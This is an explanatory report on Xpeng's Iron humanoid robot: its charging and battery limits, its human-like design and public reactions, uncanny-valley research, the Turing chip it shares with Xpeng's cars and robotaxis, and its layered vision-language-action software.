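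Xpeng says Iron can work for 90 minutes after 20 minutes of charging. The robot could therefore work for 90 of every 110 minutes, or about 82% of the time. Over 24 hours, that is at most 19.6 hours of work and 4.4 hours of charging. If Iron lost another five minutes in each cycle walking to the charger and connecting itself, the maximum would fall to about 18.8 hours of work.

Xpeng nevertheless advertises that Iron can work 24 hours a day, seven days a week. One robot can't do that if it has to leave its post to charge, but five robots taking turns could keep four at work. Iron can charge standing or sitting, so a robot at a reception desk could perhaps keep answering questions while it charges. In a shop open for ten hours, a robot that started with 1.5 hours of charge would work for about 8 hours and 20 minutes and take five charging breaks.

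Xpeng hasn't defined "work" in this figure, and standing and talking uses much less energy than climbing stairs with a load. Whatever the task, the charger has to supply energy at least 4.5 times as fast as the robot uses it, since 20 minutes of charging has to last 90 minutes. If Iron used 500 watts on average, it would need 750 watt-hours for each working period and a charger of at least 2.25 kilowatts. At 300 watt-hours per kilogram, storing that much would take 2.5 kg of battery.

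Battery wear could be a bigger problem than running time. A robot that followed this cycle day and night would charge about 13 times a day, or nearly 4,800 times a year. Manufacturers commonly rate lithium-ion batteries for one thousand to a few thousand full charges. If 20 minutes fills most of Iron's battery, continuous work could wear it out within a year or so. If it fills only a third, the robot would use about 1,600 full charges a year. A buyer would need to know the battery's capacity and rated lifetime to estimate the cost of replacements.

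### Rain and clothing

Iron can withstand splashes but not rain, and He Xiaopeng said it can't yet work outdoors in wet weather. Waterproofing a humanoid is harder than waterproofing a car's electronics, which can sit in sealed boxes. Each of Iron's dozens of moving joints needs a seal that bends or slides without adding much friction, and its heated hands have air ducts. The rain limit hardly matters in a car showroom, but it rules out deliveries or gardening on many days of the year.

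He Xiaopeng told Adorno that clothing could block the robot's sensors, weaken its sense of touch and interfere with cooling. A shop that wanted Iron to wear its staff uniform would need a version with openings for the cameras and air, and Xpeng would have to check that the touch sensors still worked through the fabric.

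## Why does Iron look so human, and why was its debut called "ominous"?

He Xiaopeng wants Iron to look human because he thinks a robot with a human form, posture and behaviour will fit better into people's work and lives. The word "ominous" comes from one headline on the technology site TechRadar about the November 2026 debut. Other writers found the robot charming, frightening or both.

### Skin, spine, walk and face

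Xpeng called the 2025 Iron "the most human-like humanoid robot", according to TechNode's *XPeng unveils new IRON humanoid robot with full solid state battery* (2025). Iron's creators describe the design as "born from within" because it copies the human body from the inside out, according to Live Science's *Watch Chinese company's new humanoid robot moves so smoothly*. Many humanoids have hard covers with visible gaps at the joints. Iron has soft skin that stretches over muscle-shaped padding and across the joints, so its outline stays continuous as it moves.

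The spine bends and twists, which helps the shoulders turn against the hips as a person's do when walking. Pandaily's *Xpeng Unveils Next-Generation Humanoid Robot “IRON,” Mass Production Planned for 2026* (2025) compared the robot's light step to walking in zero gravity. The head was much less human. It had a curved display, so Xpeng avoided the difficult job of making artificial skin smile and frown convincingly.

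The production Iron has expressive eyes and a voice that changes to convey emotion. Xpeng says it can get angry, but Adorno didn't see this at the live demonstration, where the company wanted a "gracious" robot. Александр Леви's (2026) review for the Russian radio station Kommersant FM, *«У него даже ладошки теплые»*, says Iron also gestures while it talks and bends its knees to get up from the floor.

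Xpeng has made Iron's figure plainer since 2025. Its engineers had told the technology site BGR that the earlier look was meant to be "provocative" and make people talk. Brian Gu, Xpeng's vice-chairman and co-president, now says a humanoid "doesn't require a catwalk, or a curvy body" and should suit offices, stores and lobbies. BGR's Adorno, who calls the new version "far less sexy", attributes the change to cost and scalability.

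### Does a working robot need to look human?

At the 2026 AI Day, He Xiaopeng said that a robot entering the workforce "must be highly humanoid". Gasgoo reports that he meant it should have human form, posture and behaviour so that it can "truly integrate into our lives and work", not that it should imitate humans exactly.

A humanlike robot suits human tools and buildings, and its behavior can also be easier for people to interpret. People predict one another's movements from small cues, such as a turn of the head before a change of direction. A robot that gives the same cues is easier to walk past in a busy shop, and a customer can see whether it is paying attention.

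The soft skin has a more emotional purpose. Xpeng said it makes contact "warmer and more intimate", according to RoboHorizon's *XPeng's IRON Robot* (2025). He Xiaopeng also presented the production Iron under five headings, including "emotional value", safety and business capability. He found it "particularly moving" that the robot remembers people it has met, though it doesn't need a human body to do that.

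His argument is therefore stronger for arms, hands and readable movement than for skin or a shapely figure. Xpeng's redesign supports this, because the company dropped the curves and still expects Iron to do the same shop work. Soft material does make the robot safer, though, because it cushions contact and covers joints that could pinch a finger.

A human appearance can also mislead customers about what a robot can do. Someone who sees Iron's five jointed fingers may reasonably expect it to pack a bag or fetch a brochure, and then be disappointed because its hand skills are still limited.

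### The leg-cutting of November 2025

The 2025 Iron's catwalk was so lifelike that some viewers thought the robot was a person in a costume. Xpeng first tried to prove them wrong with a video. Circuit Digest's *XPENG’s Next-Gen IRON Humanoid Needed to Prove It Wasn’t Human* quotes He Xiaopeng as saying, "Our robotics team felt quite wronged." He said the team had called him in early that morning to reshoot a video and asked him to "help us prove there's no human inside".

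The day after the catwalk, Xpeng staff showed a live audience that Iron was a robot. They cut open the covering of one leg while Iron was switched on, exposing the machinery underneath, and Iron then walked with the leg still open. He Xiaopeng said he hoped never to have to prove it this way again, according to 快科技's *何小鹏哽咽回忆机器人被质疑往事* (2026).

The episode was also excellent publicity. Jungco, in *XPENG Cuts Open IRON Robot on Stage*, called it a "theatrical reveal" and suggested that customers might soon expect lifelike performance from robots that serve them. A short walk is weak support for that prediction. The viewers' suspicion shows that Iron's gait could pass for a person's, at least on video, but it is little evidence that they would want such a machine to serve them.

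News outlets also disagreed about Iron's walk. BGR's *Xpeng Debuts Humanoid Robot With Synthetic Skin, Custom Body* said the 2025 Iron "still walks weirdly", while Live Science's headline said it "moves so smoothly".

A year later, when the production Iron walked on stage, He Xiaopeng looked it in the face and smiled. His voice broke as he recalled the doubts. He said he had mixed feelings because seeing it reminded him of the previous year's happiness and pain.

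### Where "ominous" came from

TechRadar's article of 27 November 2026 has two headlines. The one written for social media reads "Xpeng humanoid robot makes 'ominous' public debut" and then gives the co-president's forecast that Iron will reach homes in one to two years. The article's title, *Xpeng’s ‘human-like’ robot will hit homes in ‘one to two years’* (Poultney, 2026), puts "human-like" in quotation marks and leaves out "ominous".

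The quotation marks suggest that TechRadar took "ominous" from someone else, but the headline doesn't name a speaker. It applies the word to the debut as a whole and doesn't mention any threatening act by the robot. Pairing the word with the forecast about homes makes the robot sound more sinister, because people may not want to live with a machine that seems merely odd on a stage.

The article's subtitle is "We can see where those Westworld comparisons come from". *Westworld* is a television series, based on a 1973 film, about a theme park whose lifelike robots turn on people. A year earlier, Hum Urdu's *Xpeng showcases humanoid robot that blurs the line between human and machine* reported that the 2025 Iron's white, web-like exterior recalled the robots of the series. It also compared Iron's slow movements to Scarlett Johansson's in the film *Under the Skin*, and its exposed leg to a scene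 in *Terminator 2* in which a robot peels off its human skin. The site doesn't name the viewers who made these comparisons, so they are weak evidence of public opinion.

Other writers also felt some unease. Леви said his impressions were "captivating and frightening at the same time" because Iron looked so much like a living person. Before the November event, Live Science ran the headline *Eerily humanlike AI-powered robot enters mass production in China*.

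Thompson (2026), in *XPeng's 'world's most advanced' humanoid robot unveiled on stage*, was delighted by Iron's joke about stage fright, writing, "Like humans, he gets a little nervous talking in public." The article's description of the robot is less reliable because it gives the height, weight and joint count of the 2024 Iron. Xinhua's report of the conversation with He Xiaopeng did not mention any unease.

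These few articles don't show how common the unease was, and headline writers have a reason to choose dramatic words. A survey of people who saw Iron at the auto show would be better evidence.

### The uncanny valley

In his 1970 essay *The Uncanny Valley*, the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people warm to robots as the robots become more human-like, but that affinity drops sharply when a robot looks almost human, and people find it eerie. Affinity rises again once the likeness is nearly perfect, so a graph of affinity against human likeness has a valley in it. Mori thought movement would make the valley deeper. He drew the curve from intuition rather than measurements.

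One of Mori's examples was an artificial hand that looks real until somebody shakes it and feels a cold, limp grip. Iron's heated palms remove the cold. Mori also advised designers to stop before the uncanny valley and aim for an attractive shape that is clearly artificial, such as the carved wooden hand of a Buddhist statue.

Researchers have proposed several causes:

- **Mismatched features.** Realistic skin with oversized eyes looks wrong because the parts differ in how human they are.
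- **Failed predictions.** A human appearance leads the brain to expect human movement, and stiff motion violates that expectation.
- **Uncertain category.** The viewer struggles to decide whether the figure is a person or a machine.
- **An apparent mind.** A machine that seems able to feel disturbs people who believe that machines can't.
- **Disease or death.** Pale skin or an odd movement resembles signs of illness, which people may have evolved to avoid.

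Ayse Pinar Saygin and colleagues tested the idea of failed predictions in *The Thing That Should Not Be* (2012). They scanned the brains of 20 people as they watched videos of a woman, a lifelike android and the same android with its covering removed. The brain's response differed most for the covered android, which looked human but moved mechanically. Iron has nearly the opposite combination, a machine's head on a body that moves like a person's, so the result doesn't directly apply to it.

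In *Feeling Robots and Human Zombies* (2012), Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner showed people a robot's head either from the front, showing its human-like face, or from behind, showing its wiring. The face unnerved people more, and the effect was linked to a belief that the robot could feel. If Gray and Wegner are right, Iron's emotional expressions could make some customers less comfortable.

In *Navigating a Social World with Robot Partners* (2016), Maya Mathur and David Reichling showed people photographs of 80 real robots' faces. Likability rose, fell and rose again as the faces became more human, a pattern known as the uncanny valley. The faces also affected how much people trusted the robots in a game with money at stake.

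The largest effects come from a 2022 meta-analysis (a statistical combination of earlier studies) by Alexander Diel, Sarah Weigelt and Karl MacDorman. From 72 studies, they calculated an average effect of 1.01 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.22). If ratings follow a bell curve, the average rating of an uncanny figure is lower than about 84% of the ratings of the comparison figures. Many of the studies used computer-made or altered images. The effect was largest, at 1.46, for faces that researchers had deliberately distorted, and a company is unlikely to choose to build such a face.

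Martina Mara, Markus Appel and Timo Gnambs (2022) looked only at robots, combining 49 studies that had 3,556 participants in total. People liked robots more as human likeness rose from low to medium. Too few studies had tested highly human-like robots to show whether people liked them less. The evidence for a valley is therefore good for faces but much weaker for whole robots. Iron's face is clearly artificial, which may keep it out of the valley, but its lifelike walk could still disturb people.

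### Human-like robots in shops and care homes

*A Meta-Analysis on the Effectiveness of Anthropomorphism in Human-Robot Interaction* (2021), by Eileen Roesler, Dietrich Manzey and Linda Onnasch, combined 78 studies with about 6,000 participants. Human-like features had a medium-sized positive effect overall and helped most consistently in social settings. They did not clearly improve perceived safety or how well people and robots did a task. These results support making a robot greeter look somewhat human, but they give little reason to expect it to work better as a result.

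Malaika Brengman and colleagues (2021) compared a tablet kiosk at a Belgian chocolate shop with Pepper, a small wheeled robot with a cartoon-like face. Pepper was better at getting passers-by to look and stop. Xpeng could expect a similar benefit in a car showroom, though the effect may fade once robots are familiar. The result also shows that a robot can attract people without a lifelike body.

In *Service Robots Rising* (2019), Martin Mende and colleagues ran experiments comparing humanoid robots with human staff. The robots made customers more uncomfortable, and customers compensated by ordering more food or choosing goods that signal status. Presenting the robot as more of a machine weakened these reactions. A shop might welcome the extra spending, but it would be a poor basis for lasting trust.

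Care-home trials have tested both humanoid and animal-shaped robots. In a trial published in 2022, Chris Papadopoulos and colleagues gave care-home residents in England and Japan time with Pepper, a humanoid robot. Emotional well-being improved compared with usual care, but the trial had only 33 participants. Wendy Moyle and colleagues (2017) tested PARO, a robot shaped like a baby seal, in a trial of 415 people with dementia. Residents looked at and talked to PARO more than they did an identical seal with its robotic functions switched off. Neither robot resembles Iron, so Iron's effect on residents is still unknown.

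### What competitors chose

Some competitors have avoided close human likeness. The Chinese company Unitree sells the G1, a small humanoid with a hard shell and no human face. In early 2025 it cost $16,000 with three-finger hands and $21,000 with five-finger hands, according to *Humanoid Robot Price Break*. The more human hands added 31% to the price. Buyers might pay that for better grip, but they have no practical reason to if the robot only greets visitors.

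The American robot maker Boston Dynamics chose not to limit its electric Atlas, introduced in 2024, to human movement. The robot can turn its head and torso much further than a person can, so it can reverse direction without turning its whole body. This saves time in a factory but might alarm a shopper.

The design closest to Xpeng's aims may be NEO, a home robot that the Norwegian-American company 1X put on sale in 2025. It has soft padding under a knitted suit and a very simple face. Such a design gives a family much of the protection of a soft body without imitating human skin.

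Iron's human likeness makes the most commercial sense where its job includes attracting attention, as in Xpeng's showrooms. The company could measure the likeness's value there by using Iron's expressive eyes and gestures one day and a plainer setting the next, then comparing how many customers approach, stay and come back. Digitec's *Chinese company Xpeng brings Asimov robots into mass production* reports that He Xiaopeng also sees the human-like appearance as an advantage in homes, but he put commercial work first. People who live with the robot will get used to its looks, pleasant or eerie, and will probably care more about whether it can do chores such as clearing the table.

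## What do Iron, Xpeng's cars and its robotaxis share through the Turing chip?

Xpeng's current cars and its robotaxis use the same Turing chip as Iron, so car sales help pay for the robot's computer. But Iron has to power and cool a processor that suits a car.

### What the chip is and where it came from

Turing is a system on a chip, which combines several kinds of processor. XPENG says it has 40 processor cores, each of which carries out its own stream of instructions. The company also says the chip can run models with 30 billion parameters on the device itself. Parameters are the numbers that a neural network learns in training. *Xpeng details its new AI Turing chip* (Andrews, 2024) also lists two neural processing units, which specialise in the multiplications and additions that make up most of a neural network's computation.

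Yole Group's *Xpeng Turing Central ADAS SoC*, an independent teardown of the chip from Xpeng's G7 car, identifies the Taiwanese company TSMC as the manufacturer and 7 nanometres as the process. Nio's car chip uses a newer 5-nanometre process, according to Global China EV. Chips made with newer processes generally use less power for the same work, which would matter more in a robot than in a car.

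Xpeng began developing the Turing chip in 2020, 凤凰网科技 reports, citing Brian Gu's CNBC interview. The company scrapped early versions and settled the core design only in 2022, according to KrASIA's *Is Xpeng’s G7 the new benchmark for assisted driving*. Gasgoo's *XPENG completes tape-out of self-developed TURING chip* (2024) dates tape-out, when a finished design goes to the factory, to 23 August 2024. He Xiaopeng later told investors that the first chips had worked, according to SMM's *XPeng Motors to Scale Up Production of Turing Chip-Equipped Car Models* (2025). The G7 was the first car to use the chip.

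Xpeng now presents Turing as a chip for all physical AI, but DIGITIMES's *XPeng's Turing chip expands beyond cars* (2026) reports that Xpeng originally designed it for driving. Nearly all the chips still go into cars. Xpeng had shipped more than 200,000 by March 2026 and aimed to ship almost a million that year, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). If all of that year's chips went into Xpeng's own cars, and it sold as many cars as in 2025, they would average about 2.3 chips per car.

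The switch from Nvidia's chips took less than a year. Caixin's *XPeng Completes Shift From Nvidia to In-House AI Chips Across Lineup* (April 2026) reported that the mid- and high-end versions of the low-priced Mona M03 had switched to Turing chips, completing the change across the core range. Gu told CNBC that every car Xpeng now sells has Turing chips.

### How many chips each machine has

| Machine | Turing chips | Xpeng's TOPS figure |
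|---|---|---|
| 2024 Iron | not given | 3,000 |
| Production Iron | 3 | 2,250 |
| G7 Ultra car | 3 | 2,250 |
| GX car | 4 | 3,000 |
| Robotaxi based on the GX | 4 | 3,000 |

Each Turing chip provides 750 TOPS, so the current Iron's three chips provide 2,250. The 2024 Iron's 3,000 TOPS would take four, which means Xpeng has since cut the robot's computing power by a quarter. The company gave no reason, but a fourth chip would add heat, weight and cost.

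The robotaxi's figures haven't changed since Xpeng announced its plans in November 2025. XPENG (2026) repeated them when the first mass-produced robotaxi left the production line in May, and 快科技's *小鹏Robotaxi再放大招！终端市场定制车型YOYO01官宣* (2026) did so when reporting on the AI Day. The GX, an SUV sold to private customers for $58,000 according to Electrek, has the same computer. By this measure at least, a robotaxi doesn't need more computing power than Xpeng's best private car.

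Xpeng calls these totals "effective" computing power, but they are exactly the number of chips times 750, with nothing subtracted for the computing power lost when running real programs. Xpeng bases this on its claim that its customised software can use 100% of the chip's computing power. 凤凰网科技's *小鹏汽车：图灵AI第三颗芯片点亮，超级智能体上车* (2026) repeats that claim.

A TOPS total can also include chips that do separate jobs. In the G7 Ultra, two chips run the driving model and the third runs a model for the cabin, so driving gets at most 1,500 of the 2,250 TOPS. Xpeng didn't announce the activation of the third chip until August 2026, more than a year after it launched the G7. The activation was for a voice assistant that can also control the car.

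### Why TOPS says little by itself

The same chip can have several TOPS figures, depending on numerical precision, because it can multiply shorter 4-bit numbers faster than 8-bit ones. Nvidia advertises about 2,070 trillion operations a second for Jetson Thor, its computer for robots, at 4 bits and assuming that the chip can skip half the multiplications because they involve zeros. At 8 bits with nothing skipped, the figure is about 517.

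Xpeng rates the Turing chip at 750 TOPS but doesn't state the numerical precision. TechNode (2025) reported the company's claim that one Turing chip equals three of Nvidia's older Orin chips. Nvidia rates the Orin X at 254 TOPS using 8-bit numbers, and three times that is 762. If Xpeng compared the chips at the same precision, its figure is also for 8-bit numbers.

Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data from its memory, is often a tighter limit than arithmetic. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and it normally has to read all its parameters from memory for each one. The largest model that Xpeng says Turing can run is a good example:

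- **Size.** 30 billion parameters at 4 bits each take up 120 billion bits, or 15 GB.
- **Time to read it.** Xpeng hasn't published Turing's bandwidth. At an assumed 200 GB per second, reading 15 GB takes 75 milliseconds, which limits the model to about 13 tokens a second.
- **Time to calculate.** Each token needs about two operations per parameter, or 60 billion in total. At 750 TOPS, that takes 0.08 milliseconds.

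The chip would therefore spend about 99.9% of its time waiting for data. Doubling its bandwidth would make the robot talk nearly twice as fast, but doubling its TOPS would make almost no difference. Custom software could not bring the use of the chip's arithmetic units close to 100% in this task.

One published result allows a rough check of the assumed bandwidth. In August 2026, Xpeng's Liu Xianming said that a complete general-purpose language model ran on one Turing chip at more than 20 tokens a second, according to 东方财富网's *小鹏在单颗图灵芯片上运行完整通用大模型 推理速度超20Tokens/秒* (2026). At 20 tokens a second, the assumed bandwidth would let the chip read at most 10 GB per token, or 20 billion parameters at 4 bits. A 30-billion-parameter model, also at 4 bits, would need at least 300 GB per second, unless it used only some of its parameters for each token, as many recent models do. The report doesn't give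 the model's size, so the result can't confirm the assumption. Still, 20 tokens a second is faster than people speak, so it is fast enough for a shop assistant.

TOPS matters more for vision. When a model takes in a camera image, it can process all the pieces together and read its parameters only once. If an image becomes 1,000 tokens, the same 30-billion-parameter model needs 60 trillion operations to process it. That would take one Turing chip 80 milliseconds at full speed, about as long as reading the parameters. A machine that processes images from several cameras and produces little speech can use far more of its TOPS than one that mainly talks, so the chip suits driving.

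### Why Iron computes on board

According to Gasgoo, Xpeng does most of the computing on the robot rather than sending camera images to a data centre and waiting for instructions. Xpeng calls this approach "strong edge, weak cloud".

The strongest reason for on-board computing is network delay. A robot that starts to tip behaves roughly like a pole standing on its end. If its centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the ankles, a small lean grows about 1.4-fold in 100 milliseconds and 2.7-fold in 300. A slow network could easily take that long to respond, so balance should be controlled on the robot rather than from a data centre. Notebookcheck gives the same reason for the robotaxi, which has to react to traffic in real time.

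Network connections can fail, especially in lifts, basements and crowded halls. Xpeng says that Iron can navigate offline once it has walked through a place and mapped it. Local computing can also keep conversations and images off the network. In June 2026, Gasgoo reported that Xpeng's reasons for computing locally included privacy as well as speed.

Iron's 2,250 TOPS of onboard computing is easiest to justify for tasks that need both a large model and a quick response, such as watching a hand and correcting its grip. Keeping the robot upright takes little computing, and a customer who asks about a car's boot space can wait half a second for an answer from a data centre, where a much larger model could run.

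Iron's three Turing chips drain its battery and produce heat. Xpeng hasn't published Turing's power consumption, but 70 watts under load for each chip and its memory is a plausible assumption, since Nvidia rates one Jetson Thor at 40 to 130 watts. The three chips would then use 210 watts, or 315 watt-hours over a 90-minute working period. At the battery's stated 300 watt-hours per kilogram, that would take just over 1 kg of battery.

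If the whole robot used 500 watts on average, its computer would account for 42% of that. A car at motorway speed uses about 16,000 watts, so even four chips would add less than 2%. A car can also cool its computer with liquid and a large radiator, while Iron has to shed about twice the heat of a resting person through a body wrapped in padding and synthetic skin. Running the chips more slowly, or switching one off while the robot waits for customers, would save power but leave some of the advertised TOPS unused.

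He Xiaopeng told reporters in 2025 that better compilers, the programs that translate a model into instructions for the chip, might eventually let one chip replace three. That would be a modest saving for a car but a major improvement for Iron.

### What rival humanoids use

Many humanoid makers buy their computers from Nvidia. When Nvidia released its Jetson Thor module in August 2025, it named the American companies Agility Robotics, Boston Dynamics and Figure among the first adopters. Jetson Thor reaches about 1,035 TOPS when it uses 8-bit numbers and skips zeros. Iron's three chips together reach about twice that, if Xpeng counts operations the same way.

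Turing and Jetson Thor could be closer in speech. Jetson Thor has a memory bandwidth of 273 GB per second, so it could run the 15 GB model above at up to 18 tokens a second. Its 128 GB of memory also lets it hold much larger models. Outsiders would need to know Turing's bandwidth and memory size to say which computer is better for a robot.

Unitree sells a research version of its G1 with an older Nvidia module rated at 100 TOPS, less than a twentieth of Iron's figure. The G1 can still dance and do martial-arts moves because the networks that control such movements are small. Iron's extra computing power is useful mainly for understanding speech and unfamiliar scenes, and is not evidence that the robot moves better.

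Tesla comes closest to Xpeng's approach. It designs its own driving chip and showed Optimus in 2022 with the same type of chip as its cars. Sharing a chip between cars and humanoids can therefore give Xpeng the greatest advantage over robot makers that have no car business.

### Which costs fall

Designing a chip costs about the same whether a company makes a thousand or a million. According to the AI-generated summary that accompanies Caixin's *XPeng’s New SUV Shows How EV-Makers Are Reducing Reliance on Nvidia* (2025), Xpeng spent billions of yuan on its chips, and Nvidia can recover such costs more easily because it has many customers.

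If the Turing chip cost RMB 3 billion to develop, the development cost would be RMB 3,000 per chip over a million chips. If Xpeng built only robots and sold 10,000 of them with three chips each, it would be RMB 100,000 per chip and RMB 300,000 per robot, about the minimum price that He Xiaopeng has given for a whole Iron. Producing the chip for cars as well therefore makes an in-house robot chip affordable. The robots would reduce the cars' chip costs very little, because 30,000 extra chips would cut the development cost per chip by only about 3%.

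However, a robot maker without a car business wouldn't design its own chip. It could buy Jetson Thor modules, which Nvidia offered in 2025 at $2,999 each (about RMB 21,000) for orders of 1,000 or more. If Iron's three chips and their memory cost Xpeng RMB 6,000 to make (another assumption), the company would save RMB 15,000 per robot, or 5% of a RMB 300,000 price. That saving is useful, but Xpeng could save far more with cheaper hands or joints.

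The savings in cars are probably much larger. Nio's own chips cut its costs by about RMB 10,000 per car, according to a similar summary at Caixin. If Xpeng saved half as much per car on 430,000 cars a year, it would save more than RMB 2 billion annually. Those savings could cover Turing's cost without any robots, and using the chip in Iron as well would add little cost.

Gu also says Xpeng can reuse development tools and AI models, according to 孙 (2026) in *何小鹏：人形机器人定价将超30万元*. Engineers who have learned to fit a large model onto Turing for a car don't have to start again for a robot. Larger orders should also strengthen Xpeng's position with its suppliers.

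Xpeng's products can share software without sharing a chip, though. *XPENG Introduces TuringPAI, Bringing Second-Generation VLA Models to Orin-X Chips* (Sia, 2026) reports that Xpeng has adapted its driving model to Nvidia's hardware, and a lighter version is due in December 2026 for older cars with two Orin X chips. Xpeng could presumably have run its models on an Nvidia computer in Iron as well. Turing's main benefits are lower cost and more control over the design.

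### Where the needs differ

Fast image processing matters more in a car than in a robot. He Xiaopeng said that weaker chips may process only 3 to 10 images a second, and better ones 10 to 30. At 60 km/h, a car travels 3.3 metres between images at five images a second and 0.8 metres at 20. A robot walking at 1 metre a second travels 20 cm and 5 cm at the same rates. The robot needs fast reactions mostly in its joints and fingers, where small programs handle much of the control.

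A robotaxi also needs a backup because it has no driver ready to take over. TechNode reported in 2025 that Xpeng's robotaxi has two hardware systems and can switch quickly if one fails. If each system has two chips, the car must be able to drive safely on one system's 1,500 TOPS. A car can brake to a stop without its main computer, but Iron may fall on someone if it loses control mid-step. More TOPS wouldn't prevent that, but a separate controller that could lower the robot safely to the ground might.

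Xpeng still has to pay for circuit boards, cooling and safety tests for each product. A production problem at TSMC or a fault in the chip's design could also delay cars, robotaxis and robots at the same time. And because Xpeng has already paid for Turing's design, it has a reason to keep the chip in Iron even if a supplier offers one for robots that runs cooler or more efficiently.

### Selling the chip to other companies

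Volkswagen is Turing's first outside customer. He Xiaopeng said in June 2025 that Xpeng was in talks with Volkswagen and other carmakers, and Gu now says that Volkswagen uses the chip in cars for China, according to TechNode's *Xpeng plans to sell Turing chips to rival automakers and robotics companies* (2026). This shows that another large manufacturer was willing to use the chip. But Volkswagen owns shares in Xpeng and has developed a car with the company, so the deal is weaker evidence that an unconnected company would choose Turing over Nvidia.

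Xpeng set up XPENG AI Engineering in October 2026 to sell its chips, AI models and driving systems. Monika (2026), in *XPENG unveils Turing embodied intelligence architecture, advancing AI across vehicles and robots*, reports that several companies have enquired about partnerships, though these enquiries are still far from being orders. Cars offer the larger market for now. A carmaker that put two chips in each of 100,000 cars would buy 200,000 chips, enough for about 67,000 Irons at three chips each.

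Gu is also open to supplying the chip to other robot makers, but he hasn't named a customer. They would be buying a central part from a competitor, which would learn their production volumes and could favour its own robot if chips ran short. Nvidia doesn't sell a humanoid, and many robot developers already know its software. To win these customers, Xpeng would probably have to offer a much lower price or publish the power and bandwidth figures engineers need to compare its chip with Nvidia's.

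## How does Iron's software turn sight and speech into movement?

Iron's software works in layers. A dialogue model interprets what people say, a planner breaks a request into steps, and faster programs turn each step into joint movements. Xpeng has described these layers in outline, and its researchers have published papers on experimental models that control Iron's arms and hands. Where these sources lack detail, this section draws on common practice in robotics.

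### One request in a car showroom

Suppose a visitor says, "Show me the car with the biggest boot."

Iron's nine microphones pick up the words and locate the speaker, so the robot can turn to face the visitor. The request then goes to IRON VLM, Xpeng's dialogue model. A vision-language model (VLM) takes in images as well as words and answers in words. According to Xpeng's account on 东方财富网, IRON VLM combines sight, sound and context. The images can change the answer, because if the visitor is pointing at two cars, "the biggest" probably means the bigger of those two.

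The model also needs the boot volumes. Language models sometimes produce wrong figures with no sign of uncertainty, so a careful designer would have the model look up the volumes in Xpeng's catalogue. Iron might also have to ask whether the visitor means the biggest boot in the shop or in the whole range.

Next, a planner turns the goal into steps, such as answering the visitor, walking to the car, checking that they are following and pointing at the boot. If the visitor wants to look inside, Iron could press the release button or send the car a wireless command. The command would be far easier for the robot, and Xpeng could support it because it makes both machines.

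To lead the way, Iron needs its own location and the car's. It can compare its camera images with a map from an earlier walk, choose a route and adjust it as people move. The navigation program's output can be as simple as "walk forward at 0.8 metres a second and turn slowly left". A whole-body controller turns that into target angles for the legs, waist and arms, and the joint controllers supply the torque.

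| Step | What Xpeng has described | What is inferred from common practice |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing | Microphones that locate the speaker | How the software recognises the words |
| Dialogue | IRON VLM, which uses sight, sound and context | The catalogue look-up and the follow-up question |
| Planning | A task planner, and task lists set by voice or app | The steps in this example |
| Navigation | Finding its own way around | Matching images to a map, and the form of the command |
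| Whole-body control | A controller that runs on the robot | Target angles, probably at least 50 times a second |
| Joint control | Force-controlled arm joints | Corrections hundreds or thousands of times a second |

Iron barely needs its hands for this request. If the visitor asked for a brochure instead, Iron would also need a model that could guide its fingers to a few thin sheets of paper.

### From images to actions without words in between

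Iron's software uses a vision-language-action model (VLA) to turn sight and speech into movement. Some VLAs put their reasoning into words before they act. For example, a driving model might produce "the van ahead is braking, so slow down", which a later stage would turn into a braking command. This makes the reasoning easy to read, but producing the words takes time, and a phrase like "slightly left" loses detail such as the exact angle.

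In November 2025 Xpeng announced a second-generation model, VLA 2.0, which omits this intermediate step. He Xiaopeng told 36Kr that it still used "vision plus language, but not human language", according to KrASIA. He called the replacement a "physical-world language". Presumably, one part of the network passes lists of numbers to the next, as neural networks normally do, without first turning them into sentences.

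He Xiaopeng also said that Xpeng can decode the model's reasoning, for example to explain why a car did not turn left. A decoded explanation can sound plausible but be wrong. If the explanation is that a cyclist was in the way, for example, engineers could test it by removing the cyclist from the scene and checking whether the car then turns.

A model without the translation step can still follow spoken or written instructions. *IronMind* (2026), a paper by the World Model Team at Xpeng's robotics division, describes a VLA for Iron's arms and hands. One part of the network takes in a written instruction and an image from the head camera. A second part uses the first part's internal features, rather than a sentence, to produce a short series of wrist and finger movements.

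The second part uses a method called flow matching. In training, the computer mixes a recorded movement *a* with random noise *ε*:

x = (1 − u)ε + ua, with u between 0 and 1

The network receives the mixture x, the value of u, the image and the instruction, and learns to predict a − ε, the direction from the noise to the movement. When the robot is working, the program starts with pure noise and follows the predicted direction in a few steps to reach a usable movement.

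Flow matching helps when a task has several good solutions. For example, a hand can reach a cup from the left or the right, but the average of the two paths may run into the cup. Depending on the starting noise, flow matching can produce either path instead of their average.

*IronMind* controlled the real robot at 10 updates a second. That is fast enough to guide a hand towards a cup but too slow to keep a humanoid upright, so a faster, lower-level controller has to handle balance.

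### What VLA 3.0 changes

On 25 November 2026 Xpeng presented its "Turing Physical AI Architecture" (*XPENG stellt die Turing Physical AI Architecture vor*, 2026). The architecture, also called VLA 3.0, is a plan for connecting several models. VLA 2.0 remains at its centre, although the new name suggests a successor.

The architecture has three layers, which 杨 (2026), in *小鹏发布图灵具身智能架构VLA 3.0*, describes with Xpeng's nicknames for them:

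- **System 2, the "brain",** interprets goals, reasons and plans.
- **System 1, the "cerebellum",** chooses actions to suit the surroundings and the state of the body. VLA 2.0 is its foundation.
- **System 0, "instinct",** handles real-time control.

Goals and actions pass down through the layers, and the body's state and the results pass back up. For example, if the showroom visitor stopped to look at another car, System 1 could halt the robot and System 2 could then select whether to wait or talk about that car.

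Cars and robots use the same three layers. The main change from VLA 2.0 is that Xpeng now connects the driving model to planning and memory above it and to hardware control below it.

Figure, an American humanoid maker, also divides the work this way. Its Helix model, introduced in February 2025, has a System 2 that runs at 7 to 9 updates a second and a System 1 that runs at 200. In January 2026, Figure added a System 0 that runs at 1,000 updates a second.

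Xpeng said AI agents now run the training cycle of the latest VLA 2.0 version, which makes training 10 to 12 times faster. Faster training could help Xpeng improve its models sooner, but the speedup doesn't measure how well Iron does a task.

### How a humanoid learns to control its body

凤凰网科技 reports that Xpeng trained Iron's walk on hundreds of millions of frames of human movement. At 30 frames a second, 200 million frames would be about 1,850 hours of footage. Xpeng hasn't explained the whole training process, but most humanoid makers now combine reinforcement learning in simulation with imitation of people.

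In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward for good results. The simulated robot falls over at first, but the training algorithm gradually makes the better-rewarded actions more likely. A computer can run thousands of copies of the simulation at once. With 4,000 copies running at normal speed, the controller gets more than five months of practice in one hour, without damaging a real robot.

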